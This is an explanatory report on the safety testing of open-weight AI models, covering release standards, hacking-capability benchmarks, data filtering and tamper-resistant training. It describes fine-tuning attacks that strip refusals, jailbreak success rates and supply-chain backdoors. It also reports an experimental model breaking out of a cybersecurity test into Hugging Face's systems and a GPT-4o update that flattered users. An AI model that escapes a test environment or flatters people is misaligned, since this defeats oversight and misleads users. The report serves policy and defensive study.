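# Releasing AI models with open weights: safety testing, security standards and liability rules

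## What an open-weight release is, and why it needs its own rules

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Anthropic's Claude is a closed model, which customers can reach only through services whose operators hold the files. The company behind a closed model can change it, watch how people use it and switch it off. A company that publishes its weights gives up most of that control on release, but other people can then do things with the model that a closed service rarely allows.

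### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The larger gpt-oss model has roughly 120 billion of them. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit its training text, which takes a great deal of computing power. The trained weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files, some standard software and a big enough computer can run the model.

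Training can also continue from that point through fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights using a smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning a model on legal contracts, for example, makes it better at drafting them. This costs far less than the original training. Benjamin Lee, a professor of engineering and computer science at the University of Pennsylvania, explained in Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* that people can use an open-weight model "out of the box" or fine-tune it for a particular application.

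Refusal training is fine-tuning for safety. The developer gives the model many dangerous requests and trains it to decline them, until it also declines similar requests that were not among the examples. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so further training can weaken it, even by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safeguards through small, harmless-looking changes, and warns that standard evaluations often miss the damage.

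People often call open-weight models "open source", but this is usually inaccurate. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, reserves the term in *Open Language Models* (2026) for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, qualifies. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall in between because NVIDIA publishes much, but not all, of the data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has issued a definition for AI that also covers training data. Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied the data recipe this definition requires. Many licences also fail to qualify as open source because they restrict certain uses or require large businesses to get a separate agreement.

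The distinction matters a lot to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model from scratch, but much less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run or retrain a model.

### From developer to user

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how a model passes from its developer to other people. The developer, here Moonshot, trains the original model, decides whether to publish it, and chooses the training data, refusal training, tests and licence. The company put the weights on Hugging Face in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot can still post a better version or delete its own page, but it cannot change or delete the copies that other people have made.

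The host, Hugging Face, stores and distributes model files. A host can remove a file, attach a warning or make people register before they download. It can also count downloads, though the count is a poor measure of how much a model is used. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 open language models in *The ATOM Report*, explain that a company may register only one download however many customers it serves from its own copy, while automated software downloads the same small model repeatedly. Files also spread through other platforms, such as ModelScope.

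Suppose a small software firm downloads Kimi, fine-tunes it on medical correspondence and uploads the result under a new name. The firm is a modifier, and it controls how the altered model behaves, including whether it keeps Moonshot's refusals. A hospital then builds the altered model into a tool for its staff, which makes the hospital a deployer. The hospital decides what instructions the model receives, which records it can open, what filters are applied and what is logged. Much of the risk depends on these decisions. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, as saying that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model", including the permissions that an AI agent receives. A nurse who uses the tool controls only what he or she types into it.

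A person who downloads the weights to a private machine can be modifier, deployer and user at once, and then no one else can intervene.

### What a developer can no longer do

Closed services use filters, which are separate programs that scan requests and replies and block dangerous ones. A developer can publish filters alongside open weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls them trivial to disable. Another problem is that honest deployers may wrongly assume the download includes everything the developer's own service has. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI cautions that some businesses will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's products.

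Retraining is the more serious problem because it changes the model itself. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make them harder to remove. Closed models have related weaknesses. Cleverly worded prompts can get past the refusals of both open and closed models, and some of the retraining attacks that Casper and colleagues cite used fine-tuning services sold by developers of closed models. But a company that sells such a service can at least inspect the job and close the account.

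A developer can also recall an update to a model it hosts. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter its users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began to roll it back on 28 April. Users didn't have to do anything, because the company returned them to an earlier version.

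OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced the open-weight release of two models that August, under a permissive licence and with efficient use on consumer hardware as one of the aims. If a fault like GPT-4o's had turned up in them, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to. In the model card, OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models to bypass refusals, and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. According to Casper and colleagues, the larger model was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

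Open release also weakens monitoring. The operator of a closed service can check who its customers are, look for suspicious patterns across accounts and ban offenders. No one can do this for every user of an open model. The largest open models need specialised hardware, so many people use them through companies that rent out access, and those companies can monitor their own customers. But a customer banned by one provider can switch to another or use a private server.

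Finally, open models have longer supply chains, and may pass through several rounds of modification and republication in different countries before reaching a product. Casper and colleagues point out that any participant can introduce harmful behaviour, including a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a secret trigger. If the hospital's tool gives dangerous advice, the cause might lie in Moonshot's training, the software firm's fine-tuning or the hospital's own settings, and the hospital may be unable to tell which.

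### What openness makes possible

The best-documented benefit of open weights is research. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned well-known open models. It identified 258 that needed access to the weights and compared them with 137 papers that used closed models. Of the eight kinds of use it found, five are possible only with the weights, including extending a model's general training, compressing it so that it needs less computing power, and combining it with other models. Two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internal workings, mostly require the weights. Only prompting, which means sending inputs and studying the outputs, works equally well without the weights, and the researchers who used closed models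 did almost nothing else.

The sample shows the range of research that needs open weights, but it can't show how much science would disappear without them, since the reviewers chose the 258 papers because they needed weights. Closed developers could in principle offer deeper access, but Miller and colleagues note that concern for intellectual property, competition and revenue gives them reason not to. The lack of a recall mechanism also helps science, because a downloaded copy stays unchanged, whereas nobody can repeat experiments that relied on a closed model after the company retires it.

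In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but Hall reports that they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. But a model that will analyse malicious code for a defender will probably also do so for an attacker.

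Open weights help protect privacy because an organisation that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send its documents to anyone. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists this among the reasons businesses and researchers like open models, along with the freedom to adapt them. Amazon, which also rents out servers, gave similar reasons when it released the weights of its Ergo model in December 2026, citing customers who wanted to use their own hardware or customise a model with their own data (Amazon, 2026).

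Open models can save money, but the savings are easy to overstate. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored slightly lower on a general index of ability. The weights are free to download, but users still have to pay for the machines that run them. In a survey of developers that Mozilla published with the research firm SlashData, infrastructure and computing costs were the most common complaint about open models, at 27%. The survey also found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

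Open weights also let companies compete to serve the same model. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that giving away the weights made commercial sense given this shortage, since other firms could then host the model. The argument also has a political form. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Hall interviewed, questions whether a few companies should hold the most powerful systems at all.

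Some uses are hardly possible without local control. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. These projects are small, and their models are very different from the ones that worry safety researchers.

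### Who publishes the leading models

In December 2026 the most capable open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. It was about three months behind the best public closed models by the measure in machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The leading American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. Amazon's own comparison broadly supports this order. Kimi beats Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks it includes, though Ergo comes first on Amazon's internal tests. Other prominent Chinese publishers of open weights are Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Meta, NVIDIA, Google and OpenAI also publish open weights in the United States, as does Mistral in France.

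Models rank differently by downloads. Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones, and Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most of the Chinese total. About three quarters of all the downloads they track are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas rules aimed at dangerous abilities would concern only a few of the largest models. Some of the very top models in that group are Chinese, and a rule that bound only developers based in America or Europe, not hosts or deployers, would fail to cover them.

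Because a developer's control largely ends at publication, much of the risk has to be managed beforehand or by others, mainly through testing, security standards and liability rules. Testing before release estimates what a model could do if someone retrained it. Security standards protect the weights from theft while they are still private, and afterwards help people check that the files they download are genuine and safe to open. Liability rules determine who pays when an open model contributes to harm, which gives developers, modifiers, hosts and deployers a financial reason to take care.

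## Deciding what the release is compared with

Before testing a model, a developer has to decide what result would stop the release. Suppose the testers find that a retrained version can help an amateur break into a company's network. If people can already download a dozen models that do the same, publishing one more may change little, even if the ability is very dangerous. Under a marginal-risk standard, the developer may publish if the release does not materially add to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Under an absolute standard, the developer sets a limit on dangerous ability in advance, known as a capability threshold, and publishes no model above it, even if people can already download others that are.

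OpenAI relied on marginal risk when it assessed gpt-oss. The AI company Thinking Machines did the same for its Inkling models, although the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls a finding of no added danger "important but not sufficient".

### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea its standard form, a six-step framework adapted from the way security engineers analyse threats. AI-assisted hacking is a good case to try it on, because the paper works through a version of this case and the evidence has changed a great deal since.

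The first step is to name the threat, including the attacker and their resources. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, since writing malicious software and finding flaws in other people's software call for different defences. A more specific threat is a small criminal group that studies newly published security fixes to learn which flaws they repair, then attacks people who have not yet received the update. This group exploits the patch gap, which is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users.

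Even without open models, there would be some risk. Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws, some of them free, and they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But few attackers could exploit a patch gap, because doing so took either a lot of time and expertise or special access to the best closed models, according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), an experiment by the research group Epoch AI.

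The third step is to list existing defences. Software makers layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, and many pay outsiders to report flaws. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week.

The analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk only at the fourth step. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully used an open model to automate the search for flaws, and they rated the added risk as low. In October 2026, however, Ament and colleagues gave Zhipu's GLM-5.3 only the information that an outsider would have had when each version of Firefox came out. The model built a working attack on each of the six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing per version.

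That price excludes preparation, which brought the total for Firefox above $100,000. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no successful attack. The experiment shows that one serious kind of attack has become cheap, but it can't measure how much crime GLM-5.3 has caused. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that finding a way in is only one stage of an attack, and the hacker still has to set up a malicious website for victims to visit.

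Fifth, the analyst considers how easily defenders could adapt. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. They also told Mozilla about a separate flaw that the attacks on the most recent versions had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it. Open models can also help defenders find flaws.

The last step is to state the assumptions. The low rating in 2024 was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. People now dispute all of these assumptions, so a developer can't simply cite the old result for a new model.

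The same steps can produce evidence against openness. When Kapoor and colleagues applied them to sexual images of people who had not consented, they found a considerable added risk, because people were fine-tuning open image models to depict particular individuals, and non-experts could easily use the fine-tuned models.

Kapoor and colleagues also found gaps in six of the seven earlier misuse studies they reviewed, so those six could not establish an added risk on their own. What a developer should do when the evidence is weak depends on who has the burden of proof. Missing evidence favours release if developers may publish until someone demonstrates added risk, but it favours waiting if they must first show that the added risk is small. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released, which is a good reason to prefer the second rule for the most severe harms. Kapoor and colleagues don't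 claim to settle such decisions. Their framework has no method for weighing benefits against risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

Kapoor and colleagues also let the analyst choose the comparison from several options, including older technology, closed models and a hypothetical restricted release. The choice can decide the outcome. GLM-5.3's abilities were not new compared with those of leading closed models, which could already build sophisticated attacks before it appeared. But closed models come with safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated tests in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past Claude's. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so independent replication would be welcome. Kapoor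 and colleagues also warn against assuming that closed services are safe, because an operator may struggle to tell a defender looking for flaws from an attacker doing the same thing.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. For models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

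AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag by finding a closed model that performs about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their release dates. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that usually take ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched two closed models released four months earlier, in February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

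The seven-month figure comes from simulated computer networks, or cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks, so it gives this result less weight. The ranges also had no active defenders, so success on one does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

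The true lag may be slightly shorter than AISI's estimate, because the testers made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability. A figure in months also leaves out cost. A long run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with DeepSeek.

Other estimates are broadly similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's own index to place GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together and found it significantly below the newest leading models in cyber capabilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Raschka's three-month gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro is in general ability, so it does not contradict the longer estimates for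 hacking.

The lag gives defenders a few months to use the best closed models before attackers can run something similar without safeguards. In that time, they can find and repair flaws in their own software and get the fixes installed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also urged organisations to get basic security in order and adopt AI-assisted defences. Anthropic tried to use such a window in April 2026 by giving selected defenders early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to similarly capable models. But a flaw remains dangerous until users install the repair, and the Firefox experiment suggests that publishing the repair can help attackers find it.

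The risk from open models can rise even if their lag behind closed models stays the same, because both keep improving. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has "broadly held" since July, yet Kimi now matches a leading closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger security. Closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how the two OpenAI models broke into a better-protected network where the testers had not deliberately planted a way in. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model could do the same in the first half of 2027, though AISI cautions that its July measurement does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

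### When small steps add up

The main objection to measuring marginal risk is that the baseline changes with every release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with "a moving target" under its own rules, without outside oversight.

Suppose that each new open model is 5% more capable than the best one before it, on some agreed measure, and that developers treat any increase below 10% as immaterial. Every release passes, but after ten releases the best open model is about 63% more capable than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and after fifteen it is more than twice as capable.

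A small improvement in a score can also produce a large increase in harm. Imagine an attack with ten stages, and a model that has an 80% chance of getting through each. If the chances are independent, it completes the whole attack 10.7% of the time. A new model that is 5% better at each stage, with an 84% chance, completes the attack 17.5% of the time, which is a 63% increase in a single release. Developers should therefore judge materiality by completed attacks, or by another measure close to the actual harm, rather than by average scores.

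One reply to the objection is to fix the baseline, for example by comparing every release with the best open model on a set date. Another is to set an absolute threshold. A third is to allow for improvements in defence, which might cancel out some of the rise. The table applies each rule to the ten releases. In the last row, risk is capability divided by the strength of defences, and defences improve by 3% between releases.

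| Rule for release | Which of the ten models pass |
|---|---|
| Less than 10% above the previous best open model | All ten |
| Less than 10% above the original open model | Only the first, because the second is 10.25% above |
| Below an absolute threshold of 1.5 times the original capability | The first eight |
| Less than 10% more risk than at the start, after allowing for better defences | The first four |

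A fixed baseline stops the drift, but its starting date is arbitrary and becomes harder to justify as time passes. After five years, a developer might have to withhold a model weaker than dozens already in use. Someone has to be able to update the baseline, but they should do so only when defences have caught up. If new releases alone could move it, the drift would return.

An absolute threshold is based on the damage a model could do, so a careless competitor's earlier release doesn't weaken it. Developers could also share a single threshold, whereas at present each judges its own release. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers with stricter conditions for more capable models, where some weights might eventually be available only to verified users for approved purposes.

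It is hard to decide where to set a threshold. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a weakly defended simulation. Banning the publication of any model that can finish it might block useful tools, while a ban that applied only once a model had solved Zero Energy might come too late. A threshold also becomes less useful once several public models have crossed it. Withholding another then deprives users of its benefits and protects few people, which is the best argument for considering marginal risk. It makes sense to use both standards, with a threshold to trigger a closer review and a marginal comparison to show how much withholding the model would still achieve.

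Allowing for better defences is reasonable in principle, and Thinking Machines treats society's readiness as a second test alongside the model's safety. But the company admits that it has not settled how to measure readiness, and the events of autumn 2026 show how hard that is. Lambert argued that even if the weights of Claude Mythos Preview had become public in April, the result would have looked more like existing trouble speeding up than a sudden change, and noted how little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits being nervous about it.

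The number of disclosed flaws could support either side, because it rises when either defenders or attackers get better at finding them. A developer who claims credit for improved defences should at least limit the claim to protections that people have installed.

### Whether a rival would publish anyway

Some developers argue that withholding a model achieves little if a competitor will soon publish an equivalent, and there is some evidence for this. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. Axios reported in August 2026 that Chinese companies were training their open models to be better at security tasks while some American companies slowed their releases (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*).

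The argument that a release adds little risk because a rival's model offers the same ability is much stronger when the rival has already published than when the developer only expects it to. A developer that is 80% sure of its forecast still has a one in five chance of being the company that makes the ability public. Waiting can be worthwhile even if the forecast is right. If the rival is four months from publishing, defenders get four more months to prepare, provided that someone gives them access to a capable model and they use it.

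Rivals can also change their plans. Axios reported that Zhipu at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. Moonshot says it measured its model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Kimi's later results on AISI's ranges indicate that it was still not harmless, but the reduction shows that a company near the front of open development may choose to withhold some capability.

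A developer's choice can also affect what its competitors do. They can study and build on published weights, and under a marginal-risk standard each release makes the next one easier to justify. If three companies each publish because they expect the other two to, all three models are released even if every company would have preferred to wait. The argument that others will publish anyway is strongest for a company whose model is no better than several already public, and weakest for the leader in open weights, whose release sets the new baseline.

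### Whether restriction can reduce safety

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes the stronger claim that restricting open models may make the world less safe. Most countries can't train a leading model. Gomes cites research that found public cloud computing centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. If people elsewhere lose access to open weights, Gomes expects some to turn to unofficial tools or to suppliers outside Western regulation, where oversight is minimal, and others to depend more on foreign cloud companies. Limits in a single country would not prevent this, because developers in other countries would keep publishing open weights.

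That last point is hard to dispute while the leading open model is Chinese. The evidence that restriction drives use out of sight is weaker. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips past American export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade hardware controls and ignore their employers' rules, but they don't show what happens when a developer withholds weights. Private copies escape monitoring anyway, so withholding weights reduces oversight only if people who would have used the model through a monitored host move somewhere less visible.

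Gomes does not favour unrestricted release either, and would build security features into AI chips so that regulators could verify how people use the chips. Gomes acknowledges that older chips without those features would keep running for years. For the period until those chips are retired, the paper is more useful where it distinguishes restriction that leaves people with no alternative from restriction that comes with monitored, subsidised cloud access. A developer that withholds weights can offer this access immediately, which gives legitimate users less reason to look for an unmonitored substitute.

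## Building safeguards that survive modification

Under either standard of risk, a developer can strengthen the case for release by making the model less dangerous. Once the weights are public, this helps only if the change survives retraining, and refusals usually don't. Instead, developers have mainly tried filtering the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous material, or giving the finished model further training meant to keep dangerous abilities from coming back. Filtering has worked better so far, but neither approach has held up against an attacker with a little money and the right data.

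### Why refusals are easy to remove

Training a model to refuse questions about a dangerous virus usually leaves in place most of what it learned about the virus during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns from a large body of text. An attacker therefore doesn't have to teach the model any virology, only to stop it from refusing. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites earlier research in which ten harmful examples were enough to do this.

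OpenAI's researchers saw the same thing in gpt-oss before its release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe a worst-case test called malicious fine-tuning, in which they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and they found that this could happen without any loss of ability on a difficult science test.

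Many open-weight models share this problem. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, subjected 21 of them to nine kinds of tampering, then scored each from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a compliant model that has lost its abilities is of little use. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Most models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but in smaller trials two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made the models more compliant with harmful requests, though to a lesser degree.

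### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers can filter dangerous virology out of a model's pretraining data so that an attacker would have to teach it to the model. The practical difficulty is finding a small amount of dangerous text among hundreds of millions of documents.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter. They first had a language model list telltale terms from 24,453 documents on biology that someone could misuse. A simple text search then let through every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of them. The rest went to a classifier, a small model trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples to tell the dangerous material from ordinary biology. The second stage matters because a word like "pathogen" appears in advice on washing salad as well as in weapons research. Since the text search had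 already dealt with most documents, the classifier needed only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. They trained one on unfiltered text as the control. For the most strictly filtered model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8.4% of those in the main phase. For another, they used both the search and the classifier in the final phase, which kept some harmless biology text that the search alone would have removed.

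The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, after removing questions a model could answer by guesswork. On the original set, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, where chance is 25%. When the models had to judge each answer separately, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

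The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights), more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles restored none of the knowledge, although it quickly undid a different safeguard.

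These were weak models by current standards. The researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered version could answer about half the questions, and never turned them into chatbots. The 2026 studies used even smaller models, so they don't fill this gap, but they do show how the effects of filtering change as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They blocked learning from individual tokens rather than discarding whole documents, so an article about farming could lose its passage on food poisoning and keep the rest. Their largest model was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. Filtering whole documents had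 the same effect as cutting computing power about 30-fold. Both effects grew with model size, and the side effects were limited to a small loss in neighbouring areas of biology.

The same study's results on the durability of document filtering are less encouraging. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring a document-filtered model's medical knowledge took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a standard unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. With the best form of token filtering, it took 13 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues studied a different subject, used larger models and compared filtering with other methods, so the two results can both be right, but the tenfold advantage they found may not apply to every document filter.

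Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the documents it should, but only 44% of the documents it flags are ones it should catch. Making it less sensitive would save good text but let more dangerous text through. To avoid this trade-off, the paper proposes training the model on all the text while letting text labelled as dangerous change only a reserved set of weights, which the developer sets to zero at the end. What the model learns from dangerous text that the labels missed tends to end up in those weights too, so labelling errors do less damage.

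Researchers used this method to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker then had to train the model on 92 million tokens to restore it, compared with 13 million for the unlearning method and 85 to 92 million for ordinary filtering. The method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does, but is about equally durable. It also needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. The test model was small, with only 254 million parameters.

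Discarding text may have a commercial cost that these tests are too small to detect. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough computing power, training on unfiltered data works best. That study concerned filters for quality rather than safety, but a developer short of text might be reluctant to give up 8% of it.

### Why the gpt-oss filter had no clear effect

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, particularly for hazardous biology, and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two performed about equally well on biology, which suggests that the cut had little effect.

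The results most likely differ from those of *Deep Ignorance* because of how much data was removed. Half of a large body of biology text may still contain every important fact many times over, whereas *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly everything its search had flagged. Shilov and colleagues showed the effect of incomplete filtering when they tried to keep Spanish out of a model trained on English and Spanish stories. Filtering worked well when it caught all the Spanish, but much of the benefit disappeared when even a small share slipped through.

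The comparison by O'Brien and colleagues was also better controlled. Their models were identical apart from the filtering, while gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products that may differ in many ways, and those differences could easily mask a modest effect. The tests differed too. Multiple-choice questions about obscure facts are hard to answer without having read the facts, but some of OpenAI's tests asked for help with laboratory problems, where a strong reasoning model may be able to work out part of what it was never taught. Casper and colleagues think the effect of filtering may depend on details of how it is done, and complain that developers seldom publish enough of those details to check.

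Wallace and colleagues offer the reassurance that an attacker may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text, since the model is already about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. But this is only because the filter had so little effect on the model's biology ability.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering training data seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. In some experiments, filtering out toxic text even made models easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be rude, or willing to help a criminal, without any specific knowledge, while a laboratory technique depends on precise facts found in few documents. If they are right, filtering is a reasonable defence against some biological misuse but a poor one against harassment.

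### Training a model to resist retraining

Developers use tamper-resistant training to make a model behave well even after an attack on its weights, while ordinary safety training covers only the unmodified model. They simulate attacks during training and adjust the model to counter the damage.

A recent method called PATCHER, which *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* introduced in June 2026, shows how this works. The developer starts with a model whose weights are θ, fine-tunes a copy on harmful examples, and records how far each weight moved. Call that whole set of changes δ. The developer then adjusts the original weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

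α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

Here L measures how badly the model reproduces safe answers. The first term is its error after the simulated attack, and the second is its error before. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the first term. The developer then simulates a new attack on the improved model and repeats the process. Simulating a realistic attack takes many steps and a lot of computation, so PATCHER uses each δ for several rounds of correction before computing another.

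Most tests of PATCHER used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After attacks that retrained all the weights, the model with PATCHER gave harmful answers 16% to 71% of the time, depending on the attack data and the test, compared with 25% to 76% with ordinary safety training. PATCHER lowered the rate from 56% to 18% on one test, but only from 76% to 71% on the hardest.

Unlearning instead aims to remove knowledge from the model. Typically, the developer trains the model so that its internal response to texts it should forget becomes noise, while its response to texts it should retain stays the same. A related technique, circuit breaking, redirects the model's internal processing of harmful material. Developers apply both after pretraining, when the knowledge is already spread through the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why the techniques rarely remove it completely.

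Developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best result that outside testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues, for example, tested the published version of TAR, an early and influential tamper-resistant method, and found that it lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the model scored only 18% on a general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. In the PATCHER experiments, models trained with TAR did worse under attack than models with ordinary safety training.

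Much of the gap comes from how thoroughly testers search for an attack that works. An attack has many settings, such as how fast the weights change and how long training lasts, and a defence may stop one combination but fail against another. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations for each pairing of model and attack and reported the most harmful result, because a real attacker needs only one that works. They also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. None withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful.

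The defences did better against a weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After some tuning, one of them cut the harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could be useful to the hospital supplier in the earlier example, which might damage a model's refusals accidentally, but it would do little to stop someone who intends to remove them.

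### Supplied documents, shared knowledge and cheap retraining

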